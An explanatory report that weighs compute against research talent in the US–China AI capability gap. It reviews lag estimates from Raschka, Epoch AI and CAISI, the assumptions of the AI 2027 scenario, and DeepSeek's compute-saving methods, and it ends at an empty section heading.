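# Chinese AI research talent and the US–China capability gap

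## The gap between American and Chinese AI, and how researchers could change it

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are some months behind. The American companies also have far more of the specialised chips needed to train and run these models, partly because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But more of the world's leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to the latest count by the research centre Carnegie China.

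China's AI is months behind America's, which is hard to explain by either researchers or chips alone. If researchers mattered most, China should be ahead or about to be. With its small fraction of the chips, it might be years behind if chips mattered most. Which matters more is important for policy, because a government that withholds chips to stay ahead is betting that talented researchers cannot make up for the shortage.

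### Compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

A laboratory can get a better model by using more compute, the computing power that goes into training, testing and running models. It can also find better methods, such as a training procedure that wastes less compute or a network design that learns more from each example. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and it lets a laboratory get the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute.

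Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

A laboratory with a fifth of its rival's chips needs methods five times as efficient to train an equal model.

The same formula relates a shortage of chips to a lag in months. Suppose, for illustration, that the effective compute behind the best American models grows tenfold a year. A laboratory six months behind then has about 32% of the leader's effective compute, and one three months behind has about 56%. If the laboratory has only a fifth of the leader's chips, its methods must be about 1.6 times as efficient in the six-month case and 2.8 times in the three-month case. Better methods are one possible explanation for a small gap despite a large shortage. The laboratory might also put a larger share of its chips into a single training run, or use distillation, which means training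 a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Effective compute is a simplification that works best for gradual improvements. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years, also counts large changes of approach as algorithmic progress, such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models. Such changes are hard to measure as efficiency gains, because no amount of extra compute would have made a game-playing system write essays.

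Researchers contribute to the formula by improving methods, but this takes chips as well as thought. Most ideas fail, and a laboratory has to train models to learn which ones work. Experiment compute is the compute used for these tests, and a laboratory short of chips is usually short of it too. The shortage therefore slows the search for methods that would relieve it. How much it slows that search is probably the most important point of disagreement in the dispute.

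### What AI 2027 assumed about China

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shaped much of the current dispute. It follows two fictional companies, the American leader "OpenBrain" and the Chinese leader "DeepCent". In the story's 2026, China holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, through smuggled banned chips, purchases of older chips, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent does impressive work with limited compute, and its models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. OpenBrain's other competitors are three to nine months behind.

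The Chinese leadership then begins to nationalise AI research to catch up, and immediately makes the companies share information. Over about a year, the best researchers merge into one collective under DeepCent, where they pool their algorithmic insights, datasets and chips. The collective gets almost half of China's AI compute, or about 6% of the world's by the story's figures. More than 80% of new chips go to a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

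In *AI 2027*, the merger does not close the gap. OpenBrain's AI already helps with its research, so a week of work yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half would without it. China's models are weaker and help its researchers less, so it falls behind on algorithms, and its intelligence agencies start planning to steal OpenBrain's model. Pooling the country's talent makes better use of its existing researchers, but OpenBrain gains more from its better AI assistant.

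The figure for compute has held up well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that about 10% of global AI compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the United States. These shares are by location, so a chip in a third country counts for that country even if a Chinese company rents it. Chinese laboratories may therefore have access to somewhat more compute than China's share suggests. The scenario's six-month lag, an assumption its writers have since defended, is harder to check.

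### How large the gap is now

Most current measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. This is a fair proxy for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, about three months. It uses the Progress Index, a scale that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time, and measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached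 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The same model on the same index can be 52, 64 or 93 days behind, depending on the dates used. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grew to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Measured this way, a lag grows by a day every day and drops when somebody releases a stronger model. Moonshot had already opened the model to paying users on 23 October, as Willison (2026) recorded that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Using that date gives a lag of 52 days.

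Epoch AI finds longer lags. On its general capability index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, a gap similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

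The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency. In the spring of 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that model roughly equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, about four months before GLM-5.2.

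To get these figures, CAISI tested the models on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method used in school examinations, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On the resulting scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI then plotted each model's ability against its release date.

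CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, soon after its release in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) did not give the gap in months, but Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exercises in attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models did in 20 exercises on average. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on those 41 exercises, so it is a rough estimate.

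### Why the figures differ

The estimates vary partly because they cover different models tested in different months, but they also differ for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that uses another Artificial Analysis index, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI puts it eight months behind. For GLM-5.2, the tracker gives 3.4 months and CAISI's comparison gives six.

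Whether the tests are public probably explains much of this. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model towards a public test, and the questions can also end up in its training data by accident.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On three public mathematics tests, the model came within three points of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and on one of them it scored higher. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test. Part of the contrast arises because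 the mathematics tests can't show much difference when every model scores above 95%. PortBench also covers only one kind of programming. Still, the unpublished tests seem to be the better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar work, and they support the longer estimates of the gap.

The field being tested also matters, especially when it is cybersecurity. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A low hacking score for this model is partly the result of that decision, so it isn't a reliable sign of what Moonshot's researchers can build.

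Months are also an imperfect measure of the gap in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, while Raschka's method gives 95 days at release. He thought the model did better on benchmarks than in practice. He also wrote that the lag had shrunk in months but that "the months are denser now". If the frontier now moves twice as fast as it did, a three-month lag represents the same difference in ability as a six-month lag did before.

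This makes the trend less clear than headlines suggest. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, but gives no method. Better-documented work also finds the gap narrowing, but differs on its size. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

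The slope of the trend depends heavily on the starting date, though. The online tracker shows its widest gap, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while the 17-benchmark study shows its narrowest around DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The two use different tests, but a single strong release can also erase months of lag.

Limiting a comparison to open-weight models biases it against China, because some Chinese companies keep their best products closed, as ByteDance does with its chatbot Doubao.

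### Models that laboratories have not released

All these figures depend on what companies choose to release or show to testers. The actual capability gap is the time between when an American laboratory gains a capability and when a Chinese one does, and neither side announces those dates. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier with private models, and CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro also compares publicly released models.

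The size of the error depends on how long each side holds its models back:

true gap = public gap + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Suppose the public gap is three months. If American laboratories typically have a model for four months before the public gets it, and Chinese laboratories for one month, the true gap is six months. It is three months if both wait equally long, and less if the Chinese laboratories wait longer. Outsiders do not know these delays well enough to calculate the true gap.

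Some evidence suggests that the American delay can be substantial, leaving the best model a company sells far behind its best model. Anthropic at first gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, which scored 80.1 on PortBench in CAISI's tests. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, scored 60.7.

This is why Raschka's three-month gap does not refute the six-month gap in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* compares DeepCent with OpenBrain's best models, including unreleased ones. Those models also matter for the next round of research, since a laboratory can use its strongest model in its own research long before releasing it.

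### Three questions about talent

People who argue about China's researchers often conflate three claims: that talent keeps the gap small, that it can close the gap, and that it can do so quickly. Each claim needs different evidence, and calculations of effective compute show how much the claims differ.

If American effective compute grows tenfold a year, as assumed earlier, China's must also grow tenfold a year to stay six months behind. China could manage this despite a lasting chip shortage if its methods were better than American ones by a constant factor and its chip supply grew as fast as America's. Good researchers could plausibly provide that edge. It would explain a small gap today, but it would not be a reason to expect the gap to shrink.

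To catch up, China has to grow faster than the United States. Catching up in five years would require growth of about 12.6-fold a year, while doing so in one year would require about 32-fold. With chip supplies growing equally fast on both sides, all of the difference has to come from methods. To catch up in one year, Chinese researchers would have to improve their methods by about three times as large a factor as American researchers do, with less experiment compute.

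Chinese researchers could be the reason the gap is months rather than years and still not close it soon. Evidence that Chinese teams are excellent supports the claim that talent keeps the gap small. A forecast of a fast catch-up has to be based on an expected change, such as a wave of researchers returning from abroad, a merger like the one in *AI 2027*, a new supply of chips, or a method that American laboratories fail to find or copy.

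## The case that computing power decides

People who think compute decides the contest worry more about China gaining a new supply of chips than about anything else that might let it catch up quickly. They accept that Chinese researchers are excellent, but doubt that talent can make up for such a large shortage of chips. *Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project, makes this argument in detail. Many readers had complained that the group's *AI 2027* scenario underrated China's talent, companies and energy supply. The group acknowledged these strengths but kept its forecast that China would trail by three to six months through 2028.

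### How pooling shrinks a fivefold lead

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and the rest of the world 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese production. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive.

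A country's total computing power matters less for building the best model than how much of it a single project can use. The group estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. An American company's lead over a Chinese one could therefore be ten- or fifteenfold.

China could shrink that lead by pooling its chips. The group imagined that from 2026 China would put two-thirds of its compute, equal to 10% of the world's, into one national project, while American compute stayed divided among companies. It gave the leading American project 15–20% of the world's compute, up from 10–15%, because it expected companies to concentrate their compute over time. The American project would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one.

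If both sides have equally good methods and effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fivefold advantage in chips amounts to a lead of about eight months, and an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times amounts to only two to four months. The forecast of a short lag therefore depends heavily on pooling. The group thought its assumptions were generous to China, since they included poor enforcement of the export controls and a nearly complete merger by 2027.

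Newer counts give both sides smaller shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. The count excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Adding the median figure brings China to roughly 8–10% of the world's compute, or up to 2 million H100-equivalents.

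China's estimated share of computing power also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts it at about 11% in gigawatts of electrical power but only 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity to do the same work.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind 1.58 million. OpenAI's figure is about 9% of the world's compute, well below the 15–20% that the essay expected for the American leader in 2026–2027. The essay's expected ratio between the American leader and a pooled Chinese project is closer to these estimates. With two-thirds of China's chips, the Chinese project would have had 1.1–1.3 million H100-equivalents, so OpenAI had about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much compute.

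That project is still hypothetical, because companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continue to build separate models. American compute has become more concentrated, as the essay predicted. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American data-centre companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Whether chips will stay scarce

China would need a large new source of chips to escape the shortage, and the AI Futures Project did not expect Chinese factories to provide one in time. Huawei could make chips almost as good as the H100, but it relied on wafers, the silicon discs that become chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Wafers from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had lower yields and worse performance. To catch up fully, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing very fine circuits, and only the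 Dutch company ASML has built the machines for it. The group thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States also enforced strict controls on chipmaking equipment.

The AI company Anthropic expects the shortage to get worse. Its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and advocates tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Epoch's figures also show China's share falling.

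American policy could change the balance much faster than Chinese factories can. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, discussed projections for 2026 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late-2025 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China that year without chip smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the government allowed the chip sales then under discussion. Even if compute decides the race, predicting an American lead therefore also means predicting export policy, because a change in policy could undo that lead.

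### Why talent might not make up for chips

Better methods could in principle offset a shortage of chips, and China has many people who might find them. It has four times America's population and produces twice as many science and engineering PhDs. The AI Futures Project gave three reasons for thinking this talent would not be enough.

The first argument is that algorithmic secrets leak, so neither country can stay far ahead in methods. Companies learn by reading each other's papers and technical reports, using each other's models, and questioning researchers they hire from each other. Secrets are also stolen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this kind of industrial espionage happens all the time. Governments could tighten security, but the group thought that very strict rules would slow research, because many scientists would quit if they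 had to work on an isolated military base without phones.

Methods do spread between Chinese companies. In testimony to the US Congress in April 2026, the analyst Kyle Chan described how Z.ai and other Chinese laboratories adopted a form of attention that DeepSeek had developed to reduce computation. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another. The spread of this method is weaker evidence that secrets American companies try to protect also spread.

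The group's second reason is that the United States is probably ahead in methods, if either country is. It argued that American models from about the same time as DeepSeek's R1, in early 2025, probably offered more performance for the money, although R1 had performed so well for its price that China had seemed to be ahead. The group also said that DeepSeek had bought many chips before the controls took effect, though DeepSeek's true costs are disputed. Astral Codex Ten similarly found no strong evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K2 used compute more efficiently than American models. Both judgements concern models from 2025, so they don't show which country has the better methods now.

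The third reason is that research itself needs compute. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to test 50 ideas a month. If it doubles its research staff, it will have more ideas to choose from, and perhaps better ones, but it can still test only 50 unless the new researchers design tests that use less compute. That helps up to a point, beyond which the laboratory needs more chips to test more ideas.

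To estimate how much this matters, the group used its model of what happens when AI systems begin to do AI research. In an extreme case, the talent pool becomes 1,000 times larger, and every AI researcher in it is as productive as the best human researchers. Progress becomes only 25 times faster, because the amount of compute stays the same. The group supposed for the sake of argument that China might eventually have 2–4 times as much talent as the United States, and concluded that on this scale the advantage "barely even registers". This conclusion extrapolates a long way from an extreme case to a modest one, and the first additions to a research team may help far more than the last.

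The group also pointed out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that it values compute more. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, so the ratio for research alone could be much lower. A budget also reflects prices. A company may spend little on top researchers because there are few to hire, and still gain a great deal from each one.

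### If secrets leak, can the leader stay ahead?

One objection to combining these reasons is that, if secrets leak freely, American laboratories can't keep a lead in methods either, however many experiments they run.

This is true, but the basic argument doesn't need such a lead. If both sides use the same methods, the side with five times the chips has five times the effective compute. Leaks would also stop China from keeping any advantage its researchers found. Chips therefore matter more to the gap when methods leak freely.

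The objection further weakens a stronger claim by Anthropic, that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage". On this view, more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, which make the chips more useful. Leaks limit this compounding. Suppose that methods become three times as efficient each year and that a discovery takes four months to reach China. The leader's methods then stay about 1.4 times as efficient as China's. Its lead in methods grows only if discoveries take longer and longer to spread, or if the leader's progress speeds up.

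That limit affects how large a lead the United States could gain. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028: American models are 12–24 months ahead if the US government has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and restricted distillation, and only a few months ahead if it has done neither. The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and both countries' methods are equally efficient, that advantage amounts to a lead of about 12 months. A 24-month lead would also require American methods to be about nine times as efficient as China's, which is hard to imagine if secrets leak. Slower growth in effective compute would make the longer lead easier to reach with chips alone.

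Leaks also weaken the argument about experiments. A laboratory that copies a successful method doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts behind it, so a follower needs less computing power for experiments than a leader. A shortage of chips might therefore do little to stop Chinese laboratories from staying close behind. To overtake the leaders, they would have to find new methods themselves, and the shortage would hinder that much more.

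### What Chinese laboratory leaders report

Some of the best support for this view comes from China. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been his company's problem; the ban on advanced chips was. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, and one suggested that even this might be too optimistic (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026).

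Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, named compute as Chinese laboratories' greatest disadvantage. He estimated that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much. He said the shortage affected research because serving customers already took up most of his side's compute, while OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts into the next generation of models.

The lower end of Lin's range fits other estimates better than the upper end. If OpenAI had 100 times as much compute as a Chinese laboratory at the end of 2025, that laboratory would have had about 17,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 1% of China's total. That may be true of a start-up, but it seems low for a company as large as Alibaba.

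Tang Jie, co-founder and chief AI scientist of Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), warned that the gap might be widening because American companies have many models they have not released. He also thought those models had far more compute and capital behind them.

Such statements could be partly strategic, since a company that complains of a shortage may get more state support or easier access to imports. But executives also have commercial reasons not to tell customers and investors that they are likely to stay behind. Not all the speakers agreed. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within three to five years, but his conditions included progress in advanced chipmaking and more willingness to take risks in research.

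### A competitive model, but fewer experiments

Chinese models might seem too good for compute to matter so much. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would be about a year behind, yet the gap is three to eight months by most public measurements.

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, a 2025 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lennart Heim offers an explanation that still gives compute the central role. Heim, who then led compute research at the think tank RAND, compares AI chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many units or try out as many new products as a rival with ten factories. Similarly, American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training their best models, so a Chinese company with much less compute can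 match that amount by cutting back on other uses.

The cuts can fall heavily on research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American laboratory has 100 units of compute and a Chinese one has 20, and each uses 10 to train its best model. If the American laboratory uses another 50 to serve customers and the Chinese one uses 8, they have 40 and 2 units left for experiments. The two models may be equally good, but the American laboratory has 20 times as much compute for experiments, despite having only five times as much overall. A company in Lin's position can therefore release a strong model and still have little room for new ideas.

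Heim thought China's greater disadvantage would be in using AI. With ten times the compute, the United States could run about ten times as many AI workers, including AI researchers. He therefore warned American officials against treating equal benchmark scores as proof that export controls had failed.

He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. He overestimated China's progress, at least in cybersecurity, where UK AISI found the leading open-weight models six to ten months behind for most of that year. He also suggested that the controls might hurt more as training runs grew. A Chinese company might need 300,000 Huawei 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and the Huawei chips would use more energy and be harder to operate together.

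### How the AI 2027 authors' views have changed

The *AI 2027* team has, if anything, become more confident about America's lead in chips since publishing the essay. In late 2025, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the lead was tenfold and growing, and estimated that it was worth one to two years. That is much longer than the three to six months in the original essay, partly because he was comparing whole countries and not assuming a pooled Chinese project. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), he still described China as losing the race.

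The AI Futures Project has published less about how far behind China is. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the top American companies were within about two months of each other, closer than the three to nine months it had predicted, but gave no new figure for China. According to Europe 2031, the group's forthcoming work projects that China's share of compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise to about 15% by 2031, which would still leave the United States far ahead.

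The dates have changed more, which matters for China. When the group graded its predictions, it found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the rapid takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. *AI 2040*, a later AI Futures Project scenario about how governments could slow AI down, assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would otherwise arrive in 2030.

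*Why America Wins* had warned that a delay would help China. With weak enforcement of the chip controls, the group expected America's slight lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, it thought the lead could last beyond 2035. It also conceded that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff did not come until the 2030s, when Chinese chip production would be growing and China's energy supply would matter more.

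## The case that China's researchers will close the gap

Many people who expect China to catch up think its researchers can work around the shortage of chips. Their main example is DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models set off a fall in American stocks in January 2025, with Nvidia losing about $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules.

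In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Stanford's Hoover Institution, 2025), Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of more than 200 DeepSeek authors and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. They concluded that the United States "cannot assume a permanent talent lead", and that export controls and investment in computing could not solve the problem alone. Much of what it takes to build a good model is knowledge in researchers' heads, which a government can't stop at a border as it can chips. Zegart and Johnston wanted the United States to compete harder for foreign researchers and improve science and mathematics teaching in its schools. A shorter version, Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), called DeepSeek's success an early warning. In September 2026 Zegart and Johnston warned that America's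 advantages over China in scientific talent were narrowing rapidly.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same point more bluntly in May, when he said that half of the world's AI researchers were Chinese and that nobody could stop them from making progress (TMTPost, *Half of Global AI Talent Is Chinese, U.S. Curbs Are a Mistake*, 2025). According to Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese*, he was objecting to limits that would have ended sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. By October he was saying instead that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China, Fortune (2025) reported. That figure leaves out Chinese researchers working abroad, such as those at OpenAI. Huang also has a commercial interest in the argument, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China.

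In March 2026, The Economist attributed the trend to China's huge education system and its growing ability to keep its graduates, and saw the effect in who presents research at the leading conferences, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the contest is fundamentally about culture and institutions, not chips or subsidies. It overstates its case by describing DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China, since about a quarter of the researchers had a past or present connection with an American institution.

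Critics of *AI 2027* complained that its forecast ignored human talent. Zegart and Johnston don't claim that China will catch up, and they set no date for it. A large supply of researchers can close the gap only if they find methods that save enough compute, and DeepSeek's technical reports give the most detailed public record of how a Chinese team has saved compute.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

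DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Every token also goes through one shared expert. As a result, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or about 5.5%, for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The saving in computation depends on which model V3 is compared with. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, estimates that training V3 takes about 250 billion calculations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 72B both use all their parameters on every token. Llama takes 2,448 billion calculations per token, almost ten times as many as V3, while Qwen takes 394 billion, only 1.6 times as many.

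Google researchers had built mixture-of-experts models years earlier. DeepSeek used smaller experts and found a better way to keep them equally busy. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others stand idle. Laboratories usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly adjusted each expert's score instead, lowering it slightly when the expert had too much work and raising it slightly when it had too little. The adjustment changes which experts the router picks, but not how much their answers count.

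DeepSeek also reduced the memory that attention needs. A model uses all the earlier tokens when it writes a new one, so it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values. V3 compresses them into one shorter set. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, and an H800 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. The same chips can therefore serve more users at once.

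DeepSeek also did most of V3's heavy calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory the numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers are less precise and cover a narrow range, so a single very large value can force the system to round the values around it too coarsely. The engineers scaled the numbers in small groups so that one extreme value would affect only its own group. They also found that the H800 chip kept too few digits when adding up long lists of 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, they regularly moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

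In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes sparse attention, which reduces this work. A small component called an indexer quickly scores each earlier token for relevance, and the full calculation then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. The indexer still has to score every token, but it needs only a modest amount of computation because it works with much shorter lists of numbers, as *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains.

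DeepSeek added this method to an existing model, so it didn't have to train a new one from scratch. It first taught the indexer to imitate full attention, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as V3's original training used. In DeepSeek's tests, the new model performed about as well as its predecessor on both short and long texts.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines the two ideas by merging each group of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, then choosing among the entries. With a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute for each new token and 10% of V3.2's attention memory, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters per token. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention accounts for less of the compute.

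Multiplying all these figures together would exaggerate the benefit, because they apply to different jobs. Mixture-of-experts and 8-bit numbers make training more efficient, while compressed memory and sparse attention mostly make it more efficient to run a finished model on long texts. Running models more efficiently can also free compute for research. In the earlier example, a Chinese laboratory used 8 units of compute to serve customers and had 2 left for experiments. If sparse attention halved the compute needed to serve those customers, the laboratory could spend 6 units on experiments, three times as many as before. It could also do more reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones.

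### What the $5.6 million figure covered

DeepSeek's methods became famous largely because of one number. The V3 report counted 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for the final stage of training. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total is:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

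V3's main training run took less than two months on 2,048 chips. Outside calculations support this claim, which many people doubted. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. For V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI found the reported hours "if anything high" for such a model. By its figures for chip speed, the chips would have needed to run at only about 23% of their theoretical maximum.

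*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, a 2025 summary of how model size relates to cost, reached a similar result from general formulas. It predicted that training DeepSeek's V3 would take 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million, and concluded that DeepSeek had not escaped the known scaling laws. V3 was cheap for its quality, but it cost about what a well-run model of its design should.

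The more serious objection is that the figure leaves out most of the cost of reaching that design. DeepSeek itself said the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, methods and data. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the table doesn't list the cost of developing that model.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run. According to TechSpot, the estimate covered about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which alone accounted for more than $500 million. In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project said the $1.6 billion was probably closer to the real cost of training. But that isn't a fair price for V3 either, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, which also used them for trading, and the servers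 could go on to train many later models. The cost of developing V3 must lie between the two figures, and DeepSeek has not published it.

Comparisons with American companies often wrongly set the cost of one Chinese training run against an American company's whole budget. TechSpot puts the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DeepSeek said V3 roughly matched, in the tens of millions of dollars. Suppose it was $30 million. Sonnet came out six months before V3, and if methods become three times as efficient each year, a comparable model would have cost about $17 million by the time V3 came out. V3 would still have cost about a third of that, because of skill, a low assumed price for chips, or both. That would be impressive, but far short of the hundredfold advantage that some of the reaction implied.

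V3 shows that a team in China had the skill to design and run a very efficient training programme on restricted hardware, but not that the team could have done so with few chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, the final run used only about 4% of the chips available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer, which could have left plenty for the experiments that made that run possible.

DeepSeek's later models suggest that better methods haven't reduced its demand for compute. By the same formula, the main training of V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as that of V3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says the model has narrower world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less total compute, and proposes using more.

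### Why catching up could be quick

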